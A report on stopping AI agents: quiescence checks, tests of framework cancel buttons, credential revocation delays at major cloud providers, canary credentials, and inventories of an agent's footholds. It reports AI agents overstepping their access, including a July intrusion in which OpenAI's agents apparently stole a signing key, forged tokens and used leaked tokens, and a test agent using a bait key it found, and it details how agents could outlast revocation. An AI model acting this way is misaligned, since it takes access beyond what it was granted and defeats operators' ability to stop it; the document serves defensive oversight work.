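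Write *c* for the withdrawal, *b* for the barrier at some provider, and *k* for any action which that provider accepted under the old authority and had not already closed when the withdrawal took effect. Quiescence then requires, at every provider on the list, that

*c* comes before *b*, and *k* comes before *b*,

with a receipt for every such *k* and no way for it to lead to further actions. An action may fall before or after the withdrawal itself, provided that it falls before the barrier.

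Messages in transit must be accounted for because two providers can both report truthfully and still miss one. The first reports that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and the second reports that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Together, the reports suggest that all activity has stopped. Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago when they tried to determine whether a computation spread over many machines had finished, and Zhu and Wang borrow their solution. Every handoff gets a unique identifier and must end in exactly one of three ways: the receiver accepts it into a job that is itself recorded, a barrier rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The identifiers sent, the identifiers on the frozen list and the identifiers with a known ending must match one for one. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message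 and one duplicate would cancel out.

This bookkeeping is harder for AI agents than for ordinary software. A conventional program that gets no answer repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the receiving service can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, split the request in two or switch to another tool. The new attempt then doesn't match the old one, even if it has the same purpose.

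### Three verdicts, and the silent platform

A check for quiescence has three possible results. It returns "quiescent" when the evidence is complete and every item is closed. It returns "not quiescent" when there is proof that something is still live, such as an enabled job or a message with no known ending, even if other evidence is missing. For example, if Nadia knows that the nightly job is enabled, she doesn't need evidence from the mail service to know that the authority is still active. Without such proof, the check returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. Waiting never changes either of the last two results to "quiescent".

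On some platforms, an outsider can't soundly conclude that an agent's authority is quiescent. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two situations on a platform that has no way to list its pending work and no barrier to block it. In one, nothing is left over from the agent. In the other, a single delayed instruction will run next week. Everything an outsider can observe is the same in both, so declaring the authority quiescent would be wrong whenever the delayed instruction exists. The only sound answer is "indeterminate", even when nothing is left.

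The platform could change this without opening all its records. It could use a barrier that reliably rejects the old authority, even if nobody outside could see what was rejected, or enforce an expiry date on everything derived from the grant. Today's interfaces fall short of that. Zhu and Wang find that task status in the Model Context Protocol and A2A, token revocation under OAuth, and receipts from queues and schedulers each supply only part of the evidence they require. For now, a careful operator whose agent has access to several ordinary services would probably have to settle for "indeterminate".

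### Work that somebody else authorised

Deleting everything the agent's authority touched would deal with lingering effects, but it could also remove things other people need. In the counterexample, it would shut down the remote worker, which B also authorised and may depend on. B has not withdrawn its authorisation and may not know that A's agent exists. Operators would also have a reason to hesitate before using a stop procedure that regularly destroyed other people's work.

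Leaving the worker alone isn't safe either, since A's unfinished jobs could then carry on merely because B has permission. Zhu and Wang let a job survive only if its authority passes to B in an explicit step. The system checks that B's authority is current and sufficient on its own, switches the job to it, and records that the job will do exactly what it was going to do before.

Suppose Nadia's colleague Tom has separately approved the nightly job. When Nadia withdraws the agent's authority, the office can move the job to Tom's approval and keep it running. If the office's rule is that Nadia and Tom must both approve anything that reaches customers, Tom's approval is worth nothing without hers, and the job has to stop. The code host's settings page might show the same two names in both cases, so the system has to record which combinations of approvals are sufficient and which one the job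 is actually relying on. (The technical rule would also let Tom keep publishing code that the agent wrote. Whether he should is a question for the office.)

### What the stop buttons do now

A person who wants to stop an agent presses a button in the harness long before anyone checks for quiescence. Programmers usually build a harness from a framework, a ready-made library with controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting a run. Khan (2026) tested six frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

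Khan argues that such controls imply a contract with four parts:

- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions that need approval take place.
- An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action takes place twice.
- Once the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, the run causes no further effect.

Khan infers this from the names of the controls, the documentation, and a maintainer's report that treats one missing safeguard as a defect. The frameworks' makers don't promise it in a formal specification, so a failed test means that a framework behaved differently from what an operator would reasonably expect. Some of these differences may be deliberate design choices.

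The tests used small programs with no language model in them, since the question was how the framework behaves. Each program ran a tool whose "effect" was a line in a log, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. None of the six frameworks kept the whole contract. For cancellation and timeouts, the results were:

| Framework | Cancelling a tool that blocks its own thread | Cancelling a tool that can yield | After a deadline |
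|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect still lands | Stops | Effect still lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect still lands | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect still lands | Stops | Effect still lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect still lands | Stops | Stops, or refuses the set-up |
| CrewAI | Effect still lands | No result | Effect lands, then the caller hears of the timeout |
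| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect still lands | Effect still lands |

A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. When a framework runs a tool in a separate thread and the tool blocks there until it finishes, cancelling the run lets the calling code stop waiting, but the thread keeps working. In the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it, the same tool stops properly if it is written to yield control regularly. Someone who cancels a run can't easily tell which kind of tool is running.

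The deadline results vary more, which suggests that the failures are avoidable. The OpenAI SDK doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool it can't interrupt. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested them with one from the programming language. Their effects after the deadline are partly due to that combination.

Khan also tried Temporal, an engine that companies use to make long-running jobs survive crashes. A blocking job that never reported back to Temporal finished its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same job stopped in time when it sent regular progress signals, because Temporal sends cancellation requests in its replies to those signals. This is another example of cooperative cancellation, which works only if the tool checks in.

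Khan found 13 reports of such failures in the public bug trackers of three projects, which is some confirmation from outside the laboratory. Two of the reports were about cancellation, including one of a LlamaIndex run that continued to the end after its user had cancelled it. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs worked correctly. The approval controls also failed. In all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, another action in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding.

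Any late effect from a cancelled run normally comes from a single tool call that was already under way. One call is minor compared with a job that runs every night, but it can push the file that creates such a job.

### What the repairs depend on

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. After a cancellation, SoundGate blocks all actions from that run, so a leftover thread may keep computing but can't send the email or make the payment. In the tests, SoundGate blocked every failure Khan had measured and let legitimate actions through.

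The guarantee holds only if every action goes through SoundGate first. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can bypass SoundGate. Khan closes most of these gaps by having the operating system block the tool's network traffic to anywhere except SoundGate. That works on a machine the deployer controls. In Nadia's office, SoundGate could have held back the push that installed the nightly job, but it could not check the job's runs because they send no request through the office.

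Zhu and Wang put their barriers at the providers, which is where the nightly job would meet one. They support this design with a mathematical proof and 17 scripted cases. In the central cases, a worker program schedules an action, acknowledges an order to cancel, and then attempts the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases. It also went through in the one case where the system had withdrawn the authority but installed no barrier. With both the withdrawal and the barrier, the system rejected the action both times, which clearly shows that adding the barrier is what stopped it.

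However, the cases involved no real provider. The "effects" were entries in a local file, and names such as A2A only indicated the kind of service a case represented. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 doctored records, which is a good reason to trust the record-keeping. No one has tested whether a mail service or a code host would install such a barrier, or whether it would hold there.

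The proof assumes that the list of platforms is complete and that every route to an effect passes through a barrier on that list. If a listed platform provides no information, the check returns "indeterminate", which at least warns the operator. But if a platform is missing from the list, the check can return "quiescent" without any warning that the agent can still act. The 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens from July would not have appeared on any list of the access OpenAI had given its agents, because OpenAI had never granted them.

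## How quickly a credential can be revoked

A credential can keep working after its owner asks the right company to cancel it. On the large cloud services, the delay ranges from a few seconds to an hour, and in some set-ups it can reach twelve hours. Most of the difference comes from how each service checks credentials.

### Two ways to check a token

If Nadia cancels the agent's access to the support mailbox and the harness requests more mail a second later, the kind of access token the mail service issues determines whether the request succeeds.

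A reference token is a random string that contains no information about what it permits. The server storing the mail therefore has to check it with the issuer, the part of the mail service that handed the token out. If the token has been revoked, the issuer reports that it is no longer valid, and the request fails.

A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature. The mail server checks the signature against the issuer's public key and, if the token hasn't expired, returns the mail. It never contacts the issuer, so Nadia's cancellation has no effect until the token expires.

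A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer, which saves a message on every request. Microsoft uses these tokens in Entra ID, its login service for organisations, because it considers an extra round trip on every call too much overhead at its scale, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an article on tests by the security firm ERNW. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes the same trade-off for agents. A token that can be validated entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, but an online check slows every transaction. Subramanian and Sengupta think the slower check is usually worth it.

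The choice matters more when tokens have been copied. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who has copied tokens from a compromised computer can keep using them after losing access to it.

### How a cancellation reaches the services

RFC 7009, the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, defines a request that sends the issuer the token to be revoked. Google Cloud accepts these requests for tokens that belong to human users. Revoking a refresh token there also revokes the access tokens that came from it, and revoking an access token also revokes its refresh token.

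A revocation request goes only to the issuer, so it stops an agent only if the services holding the data check with the issuer. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the standard allows a revocation to reach some servers later than others.

Services can use a standard called introspection to ask the issuer whether a token is still valid. A service that asks on every request will refuse a revoked token the next time it is used. If the service reuses each answer for a minute to save time, a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute longer. Entra supports neither introspection nor the standard request for revoking a token.

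An issuer can also rely on short leases, meaning access tokens that expire quickly, instead of messages. The agent's software then has to use its refresh token regularly to get a new access token, and the issuer can refuse. This works even if a service is unreachable or its staff don't answer, provided the service checks expiry times. But short leases mean more renewals, and an outage at the issuer locks everyone out sooner. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable "without eliminating risks".

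Microsoft chose instead to have the issuer notify services when it cancels a credential. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how one system sends security events to another, and a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as the end of a session. Entra uses Microsoft's version, Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), to notify other Microsoft services when, for example, an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens.

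Another proposal, the Global Token Revocation draft, would let a security system ask for all of a user's tokens to be cancelled at once. Liu and colleagues note that the draft separates accepting the request from completing it, and allows an optional notice of completion. The notice covers only the issuer's side, so it doesn't confirm that every service has started refusing the tokens.

In one experiment, researchers rented 16 Amazon servers and set up eight gateways, checkpoints that an agent's tool calls have to pass. An identity server sent a signed cancellation to two receivers, each meant to forward it to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the cancellation, but its four gateways kept letting calls through, and 112 of 225 calls took effect, compared with none when the link worked.

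The share was close to half because the researchers had cut off half of the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. They also tested the fault with a live agent that chose its own next steps. The gateways allowed 344 calls after the cancellation, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The receiver had acknowledged the cancellation, so anyone who treated that as proof of revocation would have reported success.

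### Delays at Microsoft and Okta

An ordinary Entra access token lasts an hour by default. In an emergency, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user's account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. The user then can't get new tokens, but can keep using an application that relies on access tokens until the current one expires. This delay can be up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells responders that they cannot revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) gets around this by letting services refuse tokens that haven't expired.

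Microsoft warns that a Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW's testers triggered each type of event three times and sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused requests within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Rules based on network location took effect immediately in every test. Three measurements per case are too few for reliable averages, but they show that the delay varies by minutes between services.

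The limited coverage of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is a bigger problem than its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could read, only 33 supported CAE. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault did not. Even when a service supports CAE, the program requesting a token chooses whether CAE will cover it. An agent or thief with a stolen refresh token could therefore request an ordinary access token, which the revocation signals don't affect.

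Because Microsoft relies on signals to end CAE sessions, it lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, but not every change that should end someone's access triggers a signal. Removing a user from a group isn't one of the listed events, and Microsoft says such changes can take up to a day to take effect. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued the longer tokens, and administrators can prevent them by setting how often users must sign in.

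Agents often run under an identity that belongs to software. Microsoft supports continuous access evaluation for these identities only on requests to Microsoft Graph, a shared interface to its cloud services, and developers have to opt in, according to its *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. If they have, an administrator can mark an application as compromised and Entra will revoke its access, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes. Deactivating an application blocks new tokens but leaves existing ones valid for their normal lifetime, according to Microsoft. For agents specifically, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to stop an agent from logging in and receiving tokens, but gives no instructions for tokens it already has.

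Okta, which manages logins for other companies, has a kill switch for AI agents. To use it, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but Okta states that existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. A service that accepts self-contained tokens without checking with Okta would still accept a revoked token until it expired.

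Okta's switch is entirely manual, so signs of misbehaviour don't trigger it. The company plans to add automatic triggers, but for now it tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff.

### Delays at Google and Amazon

An access token for a Google service account lasts up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed longer lifetimes. Google Cloud states that nobody can revoke one. The token keeps working even if the customer deletes the key that produced it. To stop access sooner, the customer has to disable or delete the account, or apply a policy that denies the account access.

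Disabling the account cuts off every program that uses it, including legitimate ones. Google advises waiting at least an hour before switching it back on, since an unexpired token could otherwise start working again. A deny policy is less disruptive but slower. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change usually takes two minutes to take effect, but could take seven minutes or longer.

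API keys also take time to revoke. Google tells customers who delete an API key that "it can no longer be used to make API requests". Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested this by deleting a key and then sending three to five requests a second. In ten trials, the key kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's servers did not all receive the deletion at the same time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so an attacker could keep sending requests until one succeeded.

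Leon found that a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working in about a minute, and service-account keys in about five seconds, so the delay for older keys isn't an unavoidable result of Google's size. Google first closed Leon's report as something it wouldn't fix, then reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon recommends treating the deletion of an older key as a 30-minute operation until Google fixes the bug.

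On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the researcher Eduard Agavriloae found a much shorter gap of four seconds, during which a deleted access key could still create new credentials.

The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Delay after revocation | What can survive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra access token without CAE | 1 hour | Until the token expires | The token | Microsoft |
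| Entra access token with CAE | Up to 28 hours | Up to 15 minutes | Ordinary tokens that the same program requested | Microsoft |
| Session cookie from another application after an Entra login | Set by the application | Depends on the application, which may receive account changes only every 20 to 40 minutes | The session | Microsoft |
| Google service-account token | Up to 1 hour, or 12 if extended | No revocation, but disabling the account blocks it | The token, if someone re-enables the account too soon | Google Cloud |
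| Google service-account key | Long-lived | About 5 seconds | Tokens already obtained with the key | Leon |
| Older Google API key | Long-lived | About 8 to 23 minutes | Nothing, once the delay is over | Leon |
| AWS access key | Long-lived | About 4 seconds | New credentials created during the delay | Leon |

Code hosts can also take time to cut off access. On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building software, access used to continue for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account. Wong (2025), a product manager there, announced that the service was adopting Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) to shorten the delay.

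### What an agent can do during the delay

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, turns these delays into limits on the number of unauthorised actions. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, argues that companies designed their login systems around people, who might make one request a second. Software can make thousands. If *v* is the number of actions an agent takes each second, the most it can do after revocation is:

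| How access ends | Maximum number of actions | Example at 10 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires | *v* × lifetime | 36,000 with a one-hour token |
| The issuer pushes a cancellation | *v* × network delay | 50 with a five-second delay |
| The credential is good for *n* uses | *n* | 50 with a 50-use credential |

The first two limits allow more calls the faster the agent works. At 100 calls a second, the one-hour token allows 360,000 calls and the five-second push allows 500, but the 50-use credential still allows at most 50.

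Even when cancellation is pushed, the measured delays can leave time for thousands of calls. At ten calls a second, an agent could make 3,000 calls in the five minutes that Exchange sometimes took. At the same rate, it could send up to 13,800 requests with an older Google API key in 23 minutes, although the servers would refuse some of them.

Ten calls a second is fast for an agent that runs its model before every step. On the busiest day of the July intrusion, the actions that Hugging Face recovered averaged about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, an agent could take about 320 actions before a one-hour token expired. But an agent can also write a script that makes calls without waiting for the model, and ten calls a second is then realistic.

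Parakhin tested the formulas in a simulation, with no real agents or cloud services. In the main scenario, one simulated agent performed 100 actions in each time step, and the issuer revoked its credential at the start. The agent completed 6,000 unauthorised actions with a token that lasted 60 steps, 500 with a pushed cancellation that took five steps, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulator follows the same rules, so they confirm the arithmetic but not how a real service would behave.

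The use limit did worse in another scenario. Ten simulated banking agents worked slowly, each acting in about half of the time steps, and the issuer revoked their access when their tokens had only 20 steps left. On average, they completed 15 unauthorised actions with pushed cancellation, 30 with expiring tokens and 32 with 60-use credentials. A slow agent can take a long time to use up its allowance. For example, a 50-use credential would last 50 days at one call a day.

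If a credential limits both uses and lifetime, the maximum number of calls after revocation is the smaller of *n* and *v* × lifetime. With 50 uses and a one-hour lifetime, an agent making ten calls a second would get at most 50 calls after revocation, and one making a call every two minutes would get at most 30. The drawback of a low use limit is more frequent renewal. Parakhin calculates that a 50-use credential adds a renewal to 2% of operations, and a ten-use credential adds one to 10%.

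### Who counts the uses

A limit of *n* uses depends on somebody counting them. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. A limit counted by the agent restrains only an agent that follows the rules, because a hijacked agent could ignore the count and a thief with a copy of the credential could start a new count.

To limit how many times a credential can be used, the service that carries out the actions would have to count the uses. A large service runs on many servers, and if each kept a separate count, a 50-use credential would work 50 times on each server. The servers could share a single count, but that requires a lookup for every request, which self-contained tokens are designed to avoid. A service that did the lookup could also check whether the token had been cancelled, and refuse it immediately. Alternatively,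 the service could divide the allowance, for instance by giving ten servers five uses each. That avoids the lookup, but legitimate requests would fail whenever too many reached the same server.

The limit also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with 20 credentials, each good for 50 uses, could make 1,000 calls. Parakhin's proof assumes the agent has to go back to the issuer when its allowance runs out, and that the issuer then refuses. If the agent can issue itself new credentials, there is no limit. OpenAI's agents could do this in July after they stole the key Artifactory used to sign its tokens.

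A gap of four seconds at AWS also matters because an agent making ten calls a second could make 40 calls in that time, and would need only one to create a credential that outlasts the deleted key. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to remove the permission to create tokens from anyone who might be misusing it, and to look for new keys and accounts created during an incident.

Parakhin acknowledges that the formulas count actions but don't measure their harm, so an attacker could save its allowance for the most damaging actions. Revocation also can't make an agent forget the records it has already read.

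### The five parts of the stopping time

All of these limits start from the moment of revocation. Before that, the credential is valid, and an agent with a 50-use credential simply renews it whenever it runs out. If nobody notices an agent making ten calls a second for an hour, it can make 36,000 calls under any of the three arrangements. The time needed to end its access is better written as a sum:

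stopping time = detection + attribution + decision + revocation + propagation

Detection is the time until someone notices the activity, and attribution is the time it takes to trace it to a particular agent or credential. Someone with the authority to cut off access then has to decide to do so. Revocation is the time it takes to send all the cancellations, and propagation is the time until every service acts on them.

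In July, the steps that depended on people took far longer than propagating a revocation would have. Hugging Face took about two days to lock the agents out, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that the agents were its own. After an alert, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests.

With detection taking two days, shortening a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would reduce the total stopping time by only about 2%. Better monitoring and a prior decision about who may cut off access would save much more. (Revocation can also take a long time if responders don't know which credentials the agent has.)

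A platform can sometimes skip most of the attribution, as Hugging Face did, because it only needs to know which access to close.

Once software handles detection and the order to revoke, propagation takes the longest. If a monitor detects an intruder and orders a revocation within a second, but the token remains valid for an hour, almost all of the stopping time is spent waiting for the token to expire. Short leases and pushed revocation signals are much more useful in that case.

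### Automatic revocation with a canary credential

A canary credential is a fake that a defender leaves where an intruder might find it. It grants no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) used one to automate everything from detection to revocation in a small laboratory system, a made-up records service behind a gateway.

In a run on 14 November 2026, five agents tried to extract the records. A page that might normally leak a real key instead supplied a canary, a fake key used as bait. Three of the agents tried to use the canary, and the gateway cut each one off on its first attempt. This happened 39, 54 and 59 seconds after they received the canary. The gateway refused all 58 requests the three made afterwards, while the other agents kept their access.

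Most of those 39 to 59 seconds was the time an agent took to use the bait. Revocation was much faster. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a fake login service raised an alert, and the gateway recorded the revocation 13 milliseconds later. The intruder received its first refusal within 303 milliseconds of starting to log in. Ghifiardi had given the intruder a valid token beforehand, but the gateway blocked the client itself, so it refused the intruder's requests regardless of the token. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

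These times are short partly because the system was simple. One gateway controlled all access to one service, so a cancellation did not have to reach any other system. If an agent held tokens for several companies' services, revoking them would still be subject to the delays at each service. The experiments also used small models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and the timing test was a single observation.

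A decoy key also exposes an intruder only if the intruder uses it. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real leaked key, and the agent used the real key and ignored the decoys. In another set of trials, removing the leak alone reduced successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none. Replacing the leak with a decoy prevented no more thefts than removing it, but the gateway identified and cut off the intruder in 19 of 20 sessions.

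Automation also led to a mistake in one run, when the gateway cut off a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the page with the bait and tried to use the key it found there instead. This makes the usual argument for canaries, that legitimate users have no reason to touch them, less convincing for AI agents. Other experiments have also shown that agents sometimes use credentials nobody meant them to have.

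Ghifiardi's gateway blocks a client for only 15 minutes at a time, which limits the harm when it blocks an agent by mistake. However, a real intruder can also resume after 15 minutes unless someone investigates before the block ends or the intruder sets off another alarm.

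## Finding and revoking every credential

Revoking access quickly achieves little if the agent can use its remaining access to regain what it lost. Suppose Nadia cancels the agent's token at the code host but forgets about its access to the support mailbox. If her code-host account uses that mailbox for password resets and has no second login check, the agent can request a reset, read the message, log in as Nadia and create a new token.

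The more footholds there are, the more likely responders are to miss one. If they have a 95% chance of finding each foothold, and each search is independent, they will find all of them 77% of the time when there are five but only 36% when there are 20. This is only a rough guide, because real searches aren't independent. The evidence for several footholds can be in the same log, so responders may find them all if they have that log and miss them all if they don't.

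### How access multiplies

Cancelling a credential with the company that issued it disables every copy. There are usually too many copies to delete instead, and any left behind would still work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and searched each machine for secrets. On average, each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Copies also spread across the internet. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, traces one key that somebody pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. The key was included in a public collection of chat logs and ended up in 1,131 datasets.

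In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA learned that a contractor had put the agency's passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository. The repository came down quickly, but the Amazon keys reportedly kept working for another 48 hours (KrebsOnSecurity, *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github*, 2026). A key that gave write access through a GitHub application still worked two days after the press reported the leak (Ayrey, *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*). A week after the takedown, CISA told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that it was still working with vendors to invalidate the leaked credentials. In July, CISA said it had acted "within moments" of learning about the leak (quoted in Asokan, *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed on Public GitHub*, 2026), which may be true of the repository but doesn't fit the dates for the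 keys.

An agent can also use one credential to get a different one, and cancelling the first may then have no effect on the second.

| What the agent obtained | Does cancelling the original credential end it? | What does end it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the credential | Yes | Cancelling the original |
| An access token from a refresh token | On some services | Cancellation, or expiry |
| Another company's key, found in a mailbox or database | No | Cancelling that key with its own issuer |
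| A new account | No | Removing the account |
| A sub-agent with its own token | Depends on how the agent passed on the right | Cancelling the sub-agent's token |
| A token forged with a stolen signing key | No | Replacing the signing key |

Forged tokens are especially hard to find because the platform never issued them and has no record of them. OpenAI's agents forged tokens in July with a stolen signing key, and a later group reused the key. Replacing a signing key invalidates every token forged with it, including any that nobody has found. It also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so everyone who relied on one needs a replacement.

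### Revocation, rotation and deprovisioning

Revocation makes a credential invalid. Rotation replaces it with a new one and invalidates the old. Deprovisioning removes the identity behind the credential, along with all its rights. In the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, South warns that an agent whose credentials have only been revoked may still be registered with services that trust it. That registration can be enough to get new credentials.

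South gives the example of a company agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee. The agent needs its own lasting identity in the personnel, equipment and benefits systems, so cancelling one token would leave most of its access in place. To remove the agent, the company would delete its identity from the central login system, which would trigger the same deletion in every connected service. Each service would remove the agent from its permission lists, and someone would transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned. A standard called SCIM already does much of this for human staff, but its extension to agents was still an experimental draft when South wrote.

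Nadia's agent has no identity of its own. It reads mail under her grant and pushes code with her token, so the code host could deprovision only Nadia herself. A company that wants to remove an agent without also removing its user has to give the agent a separate identity before anything goes wrong.

Deleting that identity immediately could also destroy evidence. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that ending its access doesn't erase the record of what it did. A suspended agent would have no access, but responders could still look up what it had owned and who it had dealt with.

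Cancelling access is harder when one agent passes rights to another. The first agent can request a narrower token for its sub-agent from a central server. The server then has a record of the tokens and can cancel them, but each request adds a delay. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits avoid the delay by letting the holder make a restricted version without contacting the issuer. For example, an agent that can read a whole mailbox could make a token for reading one folder and give it to a sub-agent, which could narrow it again for a third agent.

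The issuer has no list of these descendants. If Nadia withdraws the first agent's access, the services that accept the later tokens get no automatic notice. South calls revocation in such systems a "critical, and largely unsolved, problem". A service could check every token's ancestors against a central list of cancellations, but that would bring back the delay.

South points to several partial remedies, including OpenID Provider Commands, which lets a login provider order a service to end a user's session. The provider can only send these commands to services it knows about. Almost a year later, Surapani and colleagues still listed revocation across several steps of delegation among the unresolved problems of agent identity.

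### An inventory for the office agent

Suppose the office decides to remove Nadia's agent completely. Besides the access she gave it, the agent has opened a free account with a software-testing service, using the support mailbox as its address. It has also been using a mapping company's API key that it found in a stranger's public code. A full inventory would look like this:

| Foothold | Who can list it | Who can cancel it | What may remain |
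|---|---|---|---|
| Mail grant | Nadia and the mail service | Nadia or the mail service | An unexpired access token, and any passwords the agent read |
| Code-host token | Nadia and the code host | Nadia or the code host | Jobs and keys the agent created with it |
| Login key saved on the office computer | The office, by searching the computer, and each service that accepts the key | Each service separately | Access at any service the office overlooks |
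| Nightly job | The office and the code host | The office or the code host | A run already under way |
| Key the job uses to publish the software | The office and the distribution service | The office or the distribution service | Versions already published |
| Testing-service account | The testing service, and the office if it finds the sign-up email | The testing service, or the office after resetting the password | Programs and keys inside the account |
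| Stranger's mapping key | The mapping company, and the office if the harness's log shows the agent using it | The stranger or the mapping company | The same key in the stranger's code, harmless once cancelled |

No single search would find all seven. The harness's log should show the tool call in which the agent opened the testing account, but if the agent ran a script, the log may show only that the script started. The code host's settings pages list tokens and jobs even if they don't appear in the log, but they show nothing about other companies. The office therefore has to compare the log with each platform's list, then search the mailbox for welcome messages and password resets. Deleting the mailbox early would remove one of the few records of the testing account.

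Surapani and colleagues recommend that organisations keep an inventory of each agent's credentials and capabilities. The inventory would list which tools the agent can call, which data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is responsible for it. Organisations would need to update it whenever somebody connects a new tool, since that expands the agent's access even if its code stays the same.

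Some agents will be missing from the inventory. An employee can start one with a shared key and never register it, and other services may then see only that key. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration encourages employees to skip it, so they want the approved route to be easier than the unapproved one.

### When the credential belongs to a stranger

The office can't cancel the mapping key because it has no rights over the stranger's account. It can stop its own agent from using the key and report the leak, but the key will keep working for anyone else who has it until the stranger or the mapping company cancels it.

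Contacting a credential's owner often fails. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose private keys for website certificates had leaked, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and all the affected keys and certificates were eventually revoked.

Ayrey, who runs Truffle Security, faced the same problem on a larger scale. His company's scan of public Hugging Face datasets found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They included 787 Hugging Face tokens, the kind that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset in July, and 237 of those tokens allowed changes to the platform. Emailing every owner wasn't realistic, so Truffle Security asked the issuing companies to revoke credentials in bulk.

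OpenAI and Slack cancel exposed keys, while Amazon and Google mostly don't, according to Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026), an interview with Ayrey that his company sponsored. Ayrey reports that Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, and that other users get an email instead. Issuers probably hesitate because cancelling a customer's key without warning can take the customer's service offline.

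Owners hesitate for the same reason. When GitGuardian retested working secrets from public GitHub in January 2026, it found that most still worked, including those it had first detected four years earlier:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The small differences between the years suggest that owners who don't replace a leaked secret within the first year rarely do so later. GitGuardian's explanation is plausible. The same key may be built into several programs, stored in automated jobs and shared with suppliers, and a team that can't find all those uses may leave the key alone rather than risk breaking something. GitGuardian does have a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, and it estimates that about 10% of valid secrets could do little harm.

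### Two incomplete clean-ups

Intruders broke into Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in late February 2026 and stole an access token with broad rights. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and rotated its credentials. On 19 March, the intruders used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool to code that stole secrets. Automated jobs that used those labels ran the malicious code even though their owners had changed nothing. Aqua found and contained the attack about three hours after it began, but on 22 March the intruders published more malicious files and made some of Aqua's private code public.

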